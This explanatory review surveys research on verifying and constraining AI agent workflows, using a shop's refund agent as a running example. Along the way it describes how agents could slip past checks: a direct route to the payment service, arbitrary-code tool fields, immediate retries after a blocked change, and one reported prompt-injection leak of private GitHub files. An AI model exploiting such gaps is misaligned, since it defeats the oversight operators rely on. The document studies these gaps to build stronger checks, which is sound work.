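Steps in the right order can still fail if one needs information that no earlier step has supplied. Programmers have long dealt with this by giving each step a contract. A precondition is what must be true before the step runs, and a postcondition is what will be true afterward. The shop's refund step might require an order number, an amount and a positive eligibility result. If the email step requires a refund number and the refund step's postcondition doesn't include one, a program can report the mismatch before the workflow runs.

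*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) expresses such contracts in Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its system has three layers.

The bottom layer checks the graph's structure, including whether any step reads a variable that nothing before it has written. The middle layer checks that the facts established by earlier steps imply each step's preconditions. The top layer works only after a run, comparing what happened with the postconditions to find the step that went wrong. It uses Lean for precise conditions, ordinary programs for checks such as testing a web link, and a language model for conditions written in prose.

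The middle layer relies on an assumption about the model. If $\Pi$ stands for the facts established so far, the assumption for step $v_i$ is

$$\Pi \models \text{pre}_i \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, \Pi' = \text{LLM}(v_i, \Pi) \;\text{ such that }\; \Pi' \models \text{post}_i$$

Whenever a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce a result that meets the step's postconditions, but it isn't required to do so every time. The proof therefore shows that the steps fit together if each one meets its postconditions, not how often that happens. Occasional failures at single steps still add up over a run.

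To measure the effect, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows. For each of two benchmarks, they picked three workflows that passed the middle layer and three that failed, and ran them with five other models. On 50 hard software-repair problems, the passing workflows solved 58.3% and the failing ones 43.5%, a difference of 14.8 points. On 100 questions about AI research papers, the difference was 9.1 points.

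Each group had only three workflows, so one unusually good or bad one could account for much of either difference. The passing software workflows also tended to have better retry loops and more precise variables, so verification may have partly selected workflows that were better for other reasons. The study measured completed tasks but doesn't report how many invalid actions the agents took.

A parser would miss some defects in a workflow, and so would a check on the order of steps. In one failing workflow, the instructions repeatedly told the model to use evidence from previous steps, but no step had access to the earlier conversation. Another was supposed to judge each answer to a multiple-choice question independently, but it let the model see its earlier judgements.

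A language model also wrote the contracts from the plain-English instructions, which adds another possible source of error. Wang and colleagues inspected 1,460 of the contracts' conditions by hand and found 36 mistakes, mostly conditions that were too permissive. Correcting them didn't change whether any workflow passed.

Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026), in *GraphFlow*, apply contracts to diagrams that staff can read. The diagram is the program, so the two can't drift apart. An agent can find an approved diagram, propose changes to it, fill in its parameters and launch it, but a separate engine carries out the steps. For every edge from step $u$ to step $v$, and every state $\sigma$ of the workflow's data, a proof checker must confirm that

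$$\text{Ensures}_u(\sigma) \Rightarrow \text{Requires}_v(\sigma)$$

The diagram also assigns each step to a lane for the system, an outside service, a person or an AI model. The proofs cover only steps in the system's own lanes. For steps in the other lanes, the engine logs each outcome and treats it as an assumption.

The central theorem is that any run that finishes will meet the diagram's postcondition if every action satisfies its contract, the checker accepts all the proofs, and the input meets the diagram's precondition. It doesn't guarantee that a run will finish. The theorem applies only to diagrams without loops or parallel branches, so it would not cover a refund workflow that asks the customer for a better photograph and then repeats the eligibility check. The engine could still run that workflow, with checks during the run instead of a proof.

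Morris and colleagues say they have not yet evaluated the verified part of GraphFlow. Their results come from an early version without contracts or proofs, which ran 8,728 times in three clinics during 2025. A run counted as complete once the software had created an order in the clinic's health-record system. Overall, 97.1% of runs completed, with rates ranging from 88.9% to 100% between clinics. Most failures came from missing permissions or faulty patient records, which suggests that outside systems can cause most failures once the order of steps is fixed.

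### Compiling a written procedure

Many organisations already have their procedures in prose. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) describes ARTIC, a compiler that converts such a document into a workflow. Each step declares which artifacts (named intermediate results, such as a risk score) it reads and writes. A fixed Python script runs the steps and follows the branches, and a model does the work inside each step.

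Their example is a medical procedure that sends patients to complex care if they have a high risk score or a recent acute illness. An agent following the written text might read "or" as "and". It might also give too much weight to a doctor's request for a different programme that appears in the same long context. In the compiled version, the step that decides on complex care receives only the risk score and the record of recent treatment, and the branches enforce the "or".

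ARTIC uses a language model to draft the workflow. Ordinary program analysis then measures how many branches each step contains and how much information it must handle, and the model splits the steps that are too demanding.

The compiler also checks that every artifact a step reads is available on every path to that step. For example, a procedure might require the agent to fetch a patient's medical record if the patient is high-risk, and later to compare every patient's treatment with their record. On the low-risk path, no step has fetched the record. The check finds this gap, which a human reader would probably fill in without noticing.

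ARTIC tests whether the compiled workflow means the same as the original prose, because no proof can show this. It generates test cases, has language models act out both versions, and compares the results. In one case this revealed that a compiled step checked whether a referral existed but not whether it came from someone entitled to make one. Leaving out this kind of validation lowered performance by 16 points.

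Xu and colleagues tested ARTIC on 488 cases from 11 procedures, including customer service, order fulfilment and handling dangerous goods. The table shows the average percentage of cases that three inexpensive models resolved correctly. The "code" column gives results for a program that a coding agent wrote from the same procedure.

| Model | Original text | Code | ARTIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62 | 73 | 85 |
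| GPT-OSS-120B | 46 | 73 | 82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60 | 72 | 85 |

ARTIC improved on the original text by 28 points on average. The coding agent's programs accounted for about 17 of those points, so more than half of the gain did not require artifacts or validation. Leading models might gain less because they follow written instructions more reliably.

The compiled workflows were also more consistent. On the medical procedure, they gave the correct result in all ten runs for about 72% of cases, compared with 16% for the original text. In one of the two benchmarks, compiling a procedure took a median of less than five minutes and cost less than $3 on average.

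Compilation did not help everywhere. On warehouse inspection, Qwen3-235B resolved 80% of cases from the text but only 50% with ARTIC. Another procedure requires the reader to judge whether a mismatch in a company's details is a typing error or a sign of fraud. The compiler can make that decision a separate step, but the result still depends on the model's judgement.

### What the proof covers and what it assumes

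Verifying a workflow before it runs can establish facts about the order of its steps, which steps can be reached, and the types and availability of data. Each of these findings depends on assumptions about the tools and the model.

| Property | What the shop can prove | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Every refund follows its own "check passed" step | The eligibility tool gives the right answer |
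| Reachability | Every step has a route to the end | Each step finishes, and the agent eventually leaves any loop |
| Types and data | The refund step always receives an order number and an amount | They are the number and amount that the customer meant |

The automaton tracks the names of steps but not order numbers. If the model supplies the number separately for each step, it can check order 1042 and refund order 1043 without breaking the rule as written. The shop can prevent this by having its code store the number once and pass it to both steps. The model must still read the right number from the customer's message, and searching the graph can only find errors that the rules describe.

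The proof also assumes that the agent can do only what the graph shows. *LLM-as-Code* leaves the model at each node "free to use any tool, prompt, or skill the task calls for". If the model that writes the shop's emails has access to all four tools, it can issue a refund during the email step. The graph shows only an email, so the search finds nothing wrong. The proof applies only if the shop removes `issue_refund` from every model step and lets only the code at the refund node call it.

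The program that extracts the graph can also introduce errors. Agentproof recognises human steps in LangGraph by looking for "human" in their names, so it would overlook an approver called `manager_review` and raise a false alarm. More seriously, it could mistake a model step called `humanize_reply` for a human approver and pass a workflow with no human approver. Xavier and colleagues plan instead to detect the points where LangGraph pauses a run, and say that explicit labels from developers would be the most reliable method.

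Some frameworks also let a workflow change while it runs, for example by adding another agent. The earlier proof doesn't cover the new graph, so the operator must either forbid such changes or repeat the search before the run continues.

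## Can an agent compose new workflows if each one is checked before it runs?

An agent can compose new workflows without ever running an invalid one if a checker examines every proposal first and rejects all the invalid ones. If the checker misses some, invalid workflows will still run, but less often. The checker can be a type checker, a set of tests, a second model or the graph search that verifies a fixed workflow.

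### How much a checker removes

Suppose the shop lets its refund agent draft a new workflow for each unusual request. Let $v$ be the share of proposals that are valid, $s$ the share of valid proposals that the checker accepts, and $f$ the share of invalid proposals that it accepts. Then

$$\text{invalid share of executed workflows} = \frac{(1-v)f}{vs + (1-v)f}$$

If 90% of proposals are valid, and the checker accepts all of those and 1% of the invalid ones, then $0.001/0.901$, or about 0.11%, of the workflows that run are invalid. Out of 100,000 proposals, 90,000 valid workflows and 100 invalid ones would run. Without the checker, 10,000 invalid ones would run.

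A sound checker accepts no invalid proposals, so $f$ is zero. The invalid share is then zero too, however bad the model is, though a worse model gets fewer of its proposals accepted.

With a fallible checker, the quality of the model still matters. If the checker has the same error rates but only half of the proposals are valid, about 1% of executed workflows are invalid. If one proposal in ten is valid, 8.3% of executed workflows are invalid. Rejecting valid proposals also raises this percentage, because fewer valid workflows run alongside the invalid ones.

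In *Mnemosyne*, Chang and Geng (2026) describe a system that keeps a log of committed actions, to which models can only submit proposals. If only the checker can add to the log, and it adds only actions that satisfy the rules, then every action in the log is guaranteed to satisfy them, even if the model's proposals are wrong or deceptive. Chang and Geng acknowledge that this step is simple, and that the hard parts are writing the rules and closing every other route to the log. The refund agent, for example, could bypass the checker if it also had direct access to the payment service.

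Their example of a proposal that a parser alone can't check is a family's Thanksgiving plan. The father was going to collect the grandmother on his way home from the airport, but his flight is late, so a model writes a new schedule. The schedule parses correctly, but it uses off-peak driving times during rush hour and leaves out collecting the grandmother. A checker with data on travel times and outstanding obligations would catch both mistakes.

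Chang and Geng also sent 80 proposals from four models through their checker, and the system committed no invalid action. Of the 40 proposals that the models made partway through a run, the checker accepted 24. The researchers judged validity by the declared rules, so the absence of invalid actions mainly shows that the software worked as designed. It doesn't show that the rules covered every hazard.

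### What retries can and can't do

When the checker rejects a proposal, the customer's request remains unfinished, so the obvious next step is to let the model try again. *Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) formalises this as an "atomic action pair", which joins a generation step to a guard that checks its output. The workflow advances only when the guard accepts the output. Otherwise, the model receives the guard's error message and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

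If each attempt has at least a probability $p$ of passing, whatever happened before, then the chance of failing $R$ times in a row is at most $(1-p)^R$. For a workflow of $K$ steps to finish with a probability of at least $\delta$, it is enough to allow

$$R \ge \frac{\ln(1-\delta^{1/K})}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts at each step. With ten steps and a target of 99%, ten attempts per step are enough if $p$ is 0.5, and 66 are enough if $p$ is 0.1.

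The bound is useless if $p$ is zero, and $p$ is nearly zero for some models. Thompson tested small open models (1.3 to 15 billion parameters) on three programming tasks. On a password-checking task, StarCoder2 failed all 50 single attempts but succeeded in 66% of trials with the guard and retries. Two other models stayed at 0% even with the guard and retries.

More attempts alone can't easily explain StarCoder2's improvement. It had no successes in 50 attempts, so its true success rate is probably below about 6%, and five independent attempts would produce a success at most about 27% of the time. The guard's error messages therefore probably helped.

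Thompson also had models write the guard. A model first wrote tests and then a program that had to pass them. On a task again called password validation, the largest of three Qwen models succeeded in 14% of trials and the two smaller ones in none. Both smaller models had succeeded in every guarded trial when people wrote the tests. The models' tests often expected the wrong result in unusual cases and so rejected correct programs. In the notation above, $s$ was close to zero.

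The bound also concerns only whether a proposal passes the guard. A fallible guard accepts some invalid proposals, and each retry is another chance for that to happen. If every request were equally hard, retries would leave the invalid share of executed workflows at 0.11%, because each attempt would have the same mix of outcomes. But the 90% average could also arise if the model always wrote a valid workflow for nine requests in ten and never did for the tenth. The invalid share would then still be 0.11% with one attempt per request, but it would rise to about 1.05% with up to ten attempts and 6.6% with up to 100. It rises because the easy requests all succeed at the first attempt, so every retry goes to a request for which the model writes only invalid workflows.

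*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this effect in programs checked by human-written tests. Once the researchers penalized programs that passed despite having bugs, additional attempts soon helped less and then made results worse. Weaker models also tended to have more false passes, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated this pattern on three sets of programming problems. A developer therefore can't fully make up for a weak model by giving it more attempts.

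A low pass rate is a warning sign that many passes may be false. If a checker accepts 1% of invalid proposals and only 2% of all proposals pass, about half of the passes are false. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same tendency in mathematics. When human experts re-examined answers that had passed an automatic check, false passes were more common on problems that had taken more attempts. Language models that judged the same answers underestimated the problem. A shop with a fallible checker should therefore allow only a few retries before passing the request to a member of staff. With a sound checker, extra retries only take more time and money.

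Better feedback can reduce the number of retries. *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay "half of the bill" mentioned in a message. The agent writes a script that has a model work out the amount and then transfers the money. Payments above the user's limit require confirmation, but the script doesn't ask for it. A symbolic checker, which analyzes all possible amounts at once, can find the missing confirmation step before the script runs. A failing test would reveal the problem for a single amount, and the agent might then fix the script only for that amount.

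### PlanCompiler

*PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) describes a system in which a model composes data-processing workflows from a registry of 25 building blocks that people coded in advance. The registry records each block's name, required parameters, and input and output types, such as a file path, a data table or a database connection.

Harikumar illustrates how the system works with a request to read a file of employees, keep those who earn more than 40,000, store them in a database, query the result and save it to a new file.

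1. A model, GPT-4o-mini, receives the request and the registry. It returns a plan that lists the blocks, the connections between them and their parameters.
2. A validator applies seven checks and rejects the plan if any of them fails.
3. A compiler sorts the blocks into order, copies their code into a Python program and adds the calls that pass each block's output to the next.
4. The program runs without consulting the model again.

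The seven checks confirm that:

- every block exists in the registry
- every connection joins blocks that the plan lists
- each block's output has the type that the next block needs
- the plan contains no loops
- no block is disconnected
- every block after the first has exactly one input
- every required parameter is present.

In the employee example, the model might leave out the query and connect the database directly to the block that saves a file. The type check would reject this plan because that block takes a table, not a database connection.

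The parameter check tests only whether a value is present. While developing the system, Harikumar found that a plan for a descending sort could omit the direction, default to ascending order and still pass the benchmark's criteria. He made the direction a required parameter, so the validator now rejects plans that omit it. The validator would still accept a plan that specified the wrong direction.

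He compared PlanCompiler with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote ordinary Python from the same descriptions. Each system attempted all 300 tasks three times and got credit for a task only if all three runs succeeded. The table shows how many of the 50 tasks in each group each system completed.

| Tasks | PlanCompiler | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 blocks | 50 | 38 | 30 |
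| 5–8 blocks | 50 | 36 | 23 |
| 8–10 blocks | 44 | 34 | 27 |
| 10 or more blocks | 48 | 38 | 36 |
| Missing values, data types and totals | 44 | 20 | 26 |
| Storing and retrieving data | 42 | 36 | 45 |
| All 300 | 278 | 202 | 187 |

PlanCompiler completed 93% of the tasks, GPT-4.1 67% and Claude 62%. Claude did best on storing and retrieving data. The model calls cost about $0.36 in total for PlanCompiler, $2.14 for GPT-4.1 and $18.39 for Claude. PlanCompiler cost less partly because choosing from a registry is easy enough for a small, cheap model.

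PlanCompiler failed 22 tasks. In 13 of them, the task asked for counts by group. The registry has a block for this that always names the resulting column `count`, but the model instead used a block that accepts any query written in SQL, the standard database language. Its queries ran without errors but named the column `COUNT(*)`, so the outputs failed the tests.

The validator could not have caught this, because it doesn't check the SQL. If a tool in a closed registry has a field that accepts arbitrary code, the agent can compose freely again through that field. If the refund agent had a tool that accepted any database command, it could mark an order as refunded without calling `issue_refund`.

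In the other nine failures, the validator rejected the plan because of mismatched types. Seven of these plans stored data in a database and then used a block that opens a database file. That block needs a file path but would have received an already open database connection. The validator worked as intended, but the user still got no result. Harikumar suggests adding a limited number of retries with feedback, and type errors look like a good case for this because the validator can identify exactly which link between blocks is wrong.

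Checking plans cannot explain why PlanCompiler completed more tasks, because the system makes no second attempt after it rejects a plan. The checks stopped invalid plans from running, but the additional successes must come from the registry, the tested code in its blocks and the compiler.

Some of the lead also comes from a naming convention. In about 44 of GPT-4.1's 98 failures (45%), a count column had a name such as `total` or `frequency` instead of the required one, which PlanCompiler's dedicated block produces automatically. If we didn't count this error against either system, and the affected tasks had no other faults, PlanCompiler would have completed 291 tasks and GPT-4.1 about 246. PlanCompiler's lead would shrink from 76 tasks to about 45, but it would still be clear.

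The benchmark favoured PlanCompiler in other ways. Harikumar alone designed the system, the registry and the tasks, and he chose tasks that the registry could express. The comparison models could not use error messages to repair their code. PlanCompiler had no repair loop either, but the test software replaced any faulty list of connections with a simple chain in the order the model had listed the blocks, so several of the seven checks had few errors left to catch.

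The system also handles only a single stream of data, so it can't branch or combine two inputs. A plan can't use the same block twice, so a workflow can't sort a table at two different points. The results are good evidence that a small model can reliably assemble simple pipelines from tested parts, but they provide little evidence about workflows with branches and real-world actions. *ChatSpatial* applies a similar idea to biology, in which a model chooses among more than 60 approved methods for analysing tissue samples. It recovered key findings from two published studies, which suggests that a closed registry can be useful outside simple data processing.

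### How valid parts make an invalid whole

Reading a customer's file and emailing someone outside the shop, such as a courier, are both normal parts of handling a refund. But the agent must not email a customer's file to a stranger. A checker that looks at each call separately would allow both steps, and therefore the leak.

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "permission laundering". In its example, an agent reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address, and every step passes its own permission check. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a similar case with two harmless tools, one that queries a database and one that updates a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Its checker permits each tool on its own but blocks the update when it follows the query, because the update would carry database records outside the organisation.

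Such a leak has happened. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which hidden instructions led an agent to read private files on GitHub and publish their contents. It notes that an ordinary model error could have a similar effect, so screening out malicious instructions would not be enough.

A checker can catch these sequences if it records the agent's earlier actions. The simplest version is another finite-state machine. It starts in a state that allows emails to anyone. Once the agent has read a customer's file, the machine moves to a state that blocks emails to everyone except that customer and the shop's staff. This also blocks harmless messages, such as asking a courier about opening hours, because the machine records only that the agent has read the file, not what the email contains.

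ChainCaps reduces this problem by attaching permissions to the data. Each value carries a set of places where it may go. If a tool combines values $x$ and $y$ into a new value $z$, the permitted destinations are

$$A(z) = A(x) \cap A(y)$$

Suppose a customer's file may go only to the customer and staff, while the price list may go to anyone. Summarising, translating or copying data can never add to the list of people who may receive it, so the agent can send a summary that uses both only to the customer and staff.

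This rule depends on correct labels and covers only the data movements that ChainCaps can observe between the agent and its tools. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) also uses intersections, but it applies them to the policies of the tools in a chain. In either case, someone has to decide which destinations or permissions are acceptable, and a checker can't infer this from each tool being safe on its own.

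### When the checks have to take place

A developer could check a whole workflow before it starts, but a customer-service agent often can't write a complete plan, because its next step depends on what the customer says. The checker then has to run during the conversation. Running it only before important actions, such as refunds, takes less computation, and many existing safeguards do this. A theorem in *PolicyGuide* shows when checking only those actions is enough.

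Let $P$ be the set of partial runs that the agent could still complete without breaking the rules. A first deviation is a pair $(\tau, e)$ where the run so far, $\tau$, is in $P$, but $\tau$ followed by the agent's next action $e$ is not. A schedule of checks covers this deviation if the checker runs after $\tau$ and before $e$ takes effect.

The theorem assumes an ideal checker, which permits exactly those actions that keep the run in $P$ and blocks all others. With such a checker, every possible run stays valid if and only if the schedule covers every action that could be the first to take a run out of $P$.

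If the schedule covers every first deviation, the checker stops each one before it happens, so the run never leaves $P$. If the schedule misses one, some run can reach it and execute the invalid action. A later check can't make that run valid again, because no continuation of a run outside $P$ is valid.

A guard on refunds is enough to enforce the rule that a refund must follow a successful eligibility check, because the refund is the first action that can break the rule. But suppose the shop also requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before discussing an order. The agent can break this rule by writing "your kettle went to 14 Mill Lane" to the wrong person. A guard that runs only before refunds would run too late to stop the message, and blocking a later refund would not undo the disclosure.

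Rules about the order of steps are especially common in the telecom tasks of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. *PolicyGuide* classifies 54% of the telecom requirements as ordered steps, compared with 5% for airline and 4% for retail. In telecom, the agent often tells customers to change settings on their own phones, so it can skip a diagnosis without making any tool call that a guard on account changes would inspect.

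PolicyGuide turns each written policy into a workflow graph. Before the agent answers a customer's message, a second language model works out how far each request has progressed through the graph and tells the agent which step comes next. The table compares PolicyGuide with an agent that has no guard and with PolicyGuard, an earlier system that checks only calls that change records. All three agents used GPT-5.4. The first three rows show the share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts. The last row shows the share of 160 telecom runs that reached the right result and followed the required procedure.

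| Test | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |
| Telecom, procedure followed | 17.5% | 13.1% | 56.2% |

The results fit the theorem. Checking only record changes barely improved telecom results and did not help agents follow the procedure. The small gain on retail tasks was not statistically significant. Even with PolicyGuide, 52 of the 142 telecom runs that reached the right result had broken the procedure.

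The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the system that produced these results, because the system's checker is a language model and can misjudge a step. The checker also runs mainly when the customer writes, so it can miss deviations between messages. The system blocks only the first unauthorised attempt to change a record. It then sends the agent new guidance and lets further attempts through until the customer's next message. When the researchers forced the agent to repeat a blocked change immediately, the repeat went through in all 13 test cases, so the system would be a poor way for a shop to protect refunds.

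Writing the graph into the agent's instructions worked much less well than using a separate checker. On 40 telecom tasks, the instructions alone raised the share completed in all four attempts from 25% to 32.5%, while the full system reached 67.5%. The checker added $0.34 to $0.56 per task, and conversations took more than five times as long. A program could enforce the simpler rules faster and make its rejections binding, and the language model would then check only things such as whether a customer has given consent.

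### Building the checks into a language

In Pact, a typed programming language presented in June 2026, a model writes its plan as a program. When the model generates a new type, workflow or policy during a run, Pact immediately validates it against the surrounding program. If validation fails, a recovery mechanism called self-healing starts. Pact resembles Thompson's atomic action pairs, but an action pair checks the output of one step in an existing workflow, while a Pact program can also check the structure of a new one. Pact's designers report that self-healing cut the model's output to nearly a third and halved the running time, compared with a baseline that used assertions (conditions tested as the program runs).

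According to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), if such a language enforces a property for every program that passes its type checker, and all code written by the agent must pass, the property holds for the whole system. The surrounding software must also be in the same language, including the code that handles retries. Otherwise, the shop's agent might write a workflow that correctly issues one refund, but a separate retry script might run it twice after a network error.

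Checking a workflow before it runs can't settle everything, since some paths depend on what happens during the run. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language of the same name whose compiler proves rules about the order of actions wherever it can. For the paths that remain uncertain, it leaves a monitor that checks each action as the workflow runs.

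## What is gained and lost when an agent cannot build new workflows?

An agent that can run only workflows from a fixed library tends to do better on the tasks the library covers, but it fails on all the others. Whether the restriction is worthwhile therefore depends largely on the share of incoming tasks the library covers. In direct comparisons, planning the steps in advance helped most when the steps were predictable or the model was weak. Advance planning did worst on algebra and on searches where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

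### What a fixed library leaves out

An agent with 20 tools can produce $20^6$, or 64 million, different sequences of six calls if it can use a tool more than once. Most of these sequences are useless, such as sending the same customer six emails. A library of 100 approved workflows excludes nearly all of them, including any useful ones that its designers didn't think of.

A rule excludes much less than a library does. Suppose the 20 tools include an eligibility check and a refund, and the shop's only rule is that no refund may come before the first check. About 49 million of the 64 million sequences obey it. A mask or checker that enforces this rule still lets the agent combine tools in ways nobody planned. A library limits the agent to requests that somebody foresaw, so the agent may be unable to help a customer who wants to exchange a broken kettle for a cheaper one and put the difference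 towards another order.

We can calculate how much coverage a library needs. Let $c$ be its coverage, $s$ the constrained agent's success rate on covered tasks, and $f$ a free agent's success rate on all tasks. The constrained agent completes a share $cs$ of all tasks, so it beats the free agent when

$$c > \frac{f}{s}$$

PlanCompiler completed 93% of its test tasks, and the two models that wrote their own code averaged 65%. At those rates, the constrained agent completes more tasks than the models only if its registry can express more than $0.65/0.93$, or about 70%, of the tasks it receives. Harikumar chose only tasks that the registry could express, so the share in that test was 100%.

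This calculation counts all failures alike, although refusing a request usually does less harm than refunding the wrong order. It also assumes that the free agent does equally well on covered and uncovered tasks. If its success rates on the two groups are $f_c$ and $f_u$, the condition becomes

$$c > \frac{f_u}{s - f_c + f_u}$$

Uncovered tasks are probably harder because they are more unusual. If the free agent completes 65% of covered tasks but only 30% of uncovered ones, the library must cover 52% of tasks for the constrained agent to match it. If those rates are 80% and 40%, the library must cover 75%. Once the free agent does as well as the constrained one on covered tasks, no library can make the constrained agent complete more tasks overall, so the coverage needed tends to rise as models improve.

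Each further gain in coverage also takes more workflows. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 kinds of request, and the second most common arrives half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Ten workflows would cover 39% of requests, but the shop would need 105 to pass the 70% threshold and about 470 to reach 90%. Real requests may be more concentrated than this, which the shop can check by counting them.

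### Planning a whole task in advance

*Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026) tested a milder restriction, in which the model still writes a new workflow for every task but must write all of it before seeing any results.

1. The model lists the tools to call, their inputs, and rules for small adjustments.
2. Ordinary code runs the plan without consulting the model.
3. A program looks for failed steps and empty results. If there are too many, the model may rewrite the plan once.
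4. The model writes an answer from the results.

Profile-Then-Reason (PTR) therefore calls the model two or three times, however long the plan is. Enabe compared it with ReAct, which calls the model after every result, for up to eight rounds in this test. Four models each answered 50 questions from six collections, using Wikipedia search and lookup. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the four models.

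| Questions | PTR | ReAct | Models that did better with PTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 75.5 | 49.0 | 4 of 4 |
| Search-engine queries (NQ-Open) | 35.2 | 6.0 | 4 of 4 |
| Yes/no questions that need several facts (StrategyQA) | 73.0 | 66.0 | 3 of 4 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 85.9 | 73.0 | 3 of 4 |
| Algebra (AQuA-RAT) | 53.5 | 65.5 | 1 of 4 |
| Questions that need two linked articles (HotPotQA) | 8.6 | 21.8 | 1 of 4 |

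PTR did better than ReAct in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and question type, and its total cost was 12% lower. It did worse on HotPotQA, where a typical question is which university the director of *Inception* attended. The agent has to find the director before it can look up his education. If the first search returns the wrong page, ReAct can search again with different words, while PTR has to continue with its plan or use its only rewrite.

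GPT-5.4 scored 78% on algebra with ReAct but 32% with PTR. Enabe suggests that the plan's rigid format interferes with free symbolic reasoning. There was also little worth planning, because neither Wikipedia tool helps much with algebra.

GPT-4o-Mini, the weakest of the four models, did better with PTR on all six collections. The other three models did better with PTR in 10 of their 18 comparisons and worse in the other 8. This weakens the case for expecting PTR's lead to extend to the stronger models of late 2026.

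The lead is also less certain because each combination ran only once, and Enabe warns that differences below about 10 points may not be statistically significant. Among the combinations with larger differences, PTR won 11 and ReAct won 5.

The scoring may have favoured PTR too. For trivia, search-engine queries and HotPotQA, an answer had to match an accepted one exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation, spacing and articles, so a correct answer in a full sentence scored zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% on the search-engine queries with ReAct, which looks more like a formatting problem than a lack of knowledge. On the other three collections, where software extracted a number, a letter, or a yes or no from the response, PTR's average lead was less than three points.

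### Specialist and general-purpose systems

In *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026), Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia studied a different restriction, on the system that builds an agent. Their specialist system follows a template to turn a business-process diagram into a working agent. It splits the diagram into steps, writes and tests a tool for each step, and then assembles the tools and a prompt into an agent. They compared it with Roo and Cline, two general-purpose coding assistants given the same diagrams and the same underlying model.

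The test used ten workflows of 9 to 52 nodes each, including order fulfilment and fraud costs. Each system had to produce ten working agents per workflow. The researchers then ran the agents on every combination of conditions in the diagrams, 30,543 test cases in all.

| | Specialist | Cline | Roo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with exactly the right tool calls | 57.7% | 48.6% | 38.1% |
| Missed calls per run | 0.86 | 2.05 | 1.76 |
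| Unnecessary calls per run | 0.37 | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| Tokens used to build one agent | 55,000 | 1,045,000 | 1,502,000 |
| Attempts needed for 100 working agents | 117 | 117 | 137 |

The specialist system's agents followed the diagrams more closely and took far fewer tokens to build. But the template produced a working agent no more often than Cline did. Missed calls were the most common error for all three systems, as they were in *MANTRA*. Borman and colleagues found that agents from the general-purpose systems tended to answer as soon as they had enough information, without completing the remaining steps.

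The specialist scored only 57.7%, even though the diagram and the inputs allowed just one correct path in every test case. A fixed program that followed the diagram should take that path every time, but all three systems built ReAct agents, which choose their own steps as they run. Borman and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed graph could execute these workflows, but they chose ReAct because real customers correct themselves and change their minds. No customer did so in these tests. The template scored 9 points higher than Cline, and running the diagram as fixed code might have added another 42.

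The comparison also favoured the specialist, because the researchers who designed it drew the ten workflows themselves and ran Roo and Cline with default settings. They add that people need time to design and test a template, so using one makes little sense for a demonstration or a short-lived project.

### When a customer's words don't fit the workflow

A system can have the right steps in its library and still fail because it can't interpret what people say. *Medication counseling with large language models* (Sabel, Wingren and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a system built to advise pharmacy customers about emergency contraceptive pills. Finnish law requires extra counselling for these pills even though they need no prescription. The researchers divided the procedure into 35 goals and sub-goals, such as asking about allergies and explaining side effects.

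The first version moved through a fixed graph of conversational states, which proved too rigid. The pharmacy's table of health risks lists "Severe Malabsorption Disorder", but a customer is more likely to mention Crohn's disease. It also lists asthma only for people who take glucocorticoids, and few customers would volunteer that they take them.

Leaving the interpretation entirely to a language model was too unreliable. When a customer's word resembled several entries in the table, such as potato starch and corn starch, the model might pick the first, pick none, or search for the customer's original word again.

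The final design has three agents. The first talks to the customer, following a written specification of the conversation. The second converts the customer's conditions into the terms in the table, and the third looks up which pills are safe. A matching tool finds similar entries, and if it returns more than one, the agent should ask the customer which one they mean. The third agent repeats the match with a stricter threshold in case the second made a mistake.

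Sabel and colleagues report no success rates for any of these versions, so their account is mainly useful for describing where the rigid design failed. The pharmacy needed flexibility in interpreting the customer's words, but its required sequence of topics stayed the same. A designer with this problem can let the model interpret each answer while code decides which question comes next. The pharmacy's prototype also uses a model to choose the next question, and the researchers found that it could skip a step when the conversation departed from the specification.

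### Agents that write code as actions

The case for free composition is stronger when a task needs loops, conditions and intermediate results. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle and the shop has to deal with 40 orders. An agent that calls one tool at a time must make 40 eligibility checks and up to 40 refunds, copying the order number correctly each time. An agent that writes code can do all of this with one short loop, even if no one has built a workflow for recalls.

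In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early case for having agents write their actions as code, an approach they call CodeAct. They gave 17 models 82 tasks that typically required several tools, and had the models write their actions as Python code, as JSON or as plain text in a set format. Code produced the highest success rate, or tied for it, with 12 of the 17 models. The best model, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, completed 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It averaged 5.5 turns per task with code and more than 7.5 with the other formats.

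The weaker models gained little from code. No open model completed more than 16% of the tasks in any format. Wang and colleagues observe that more capable models gained more from code. The pattern was the reverse with PTR, where the weakest model benefited most consistently from a fixed plan.

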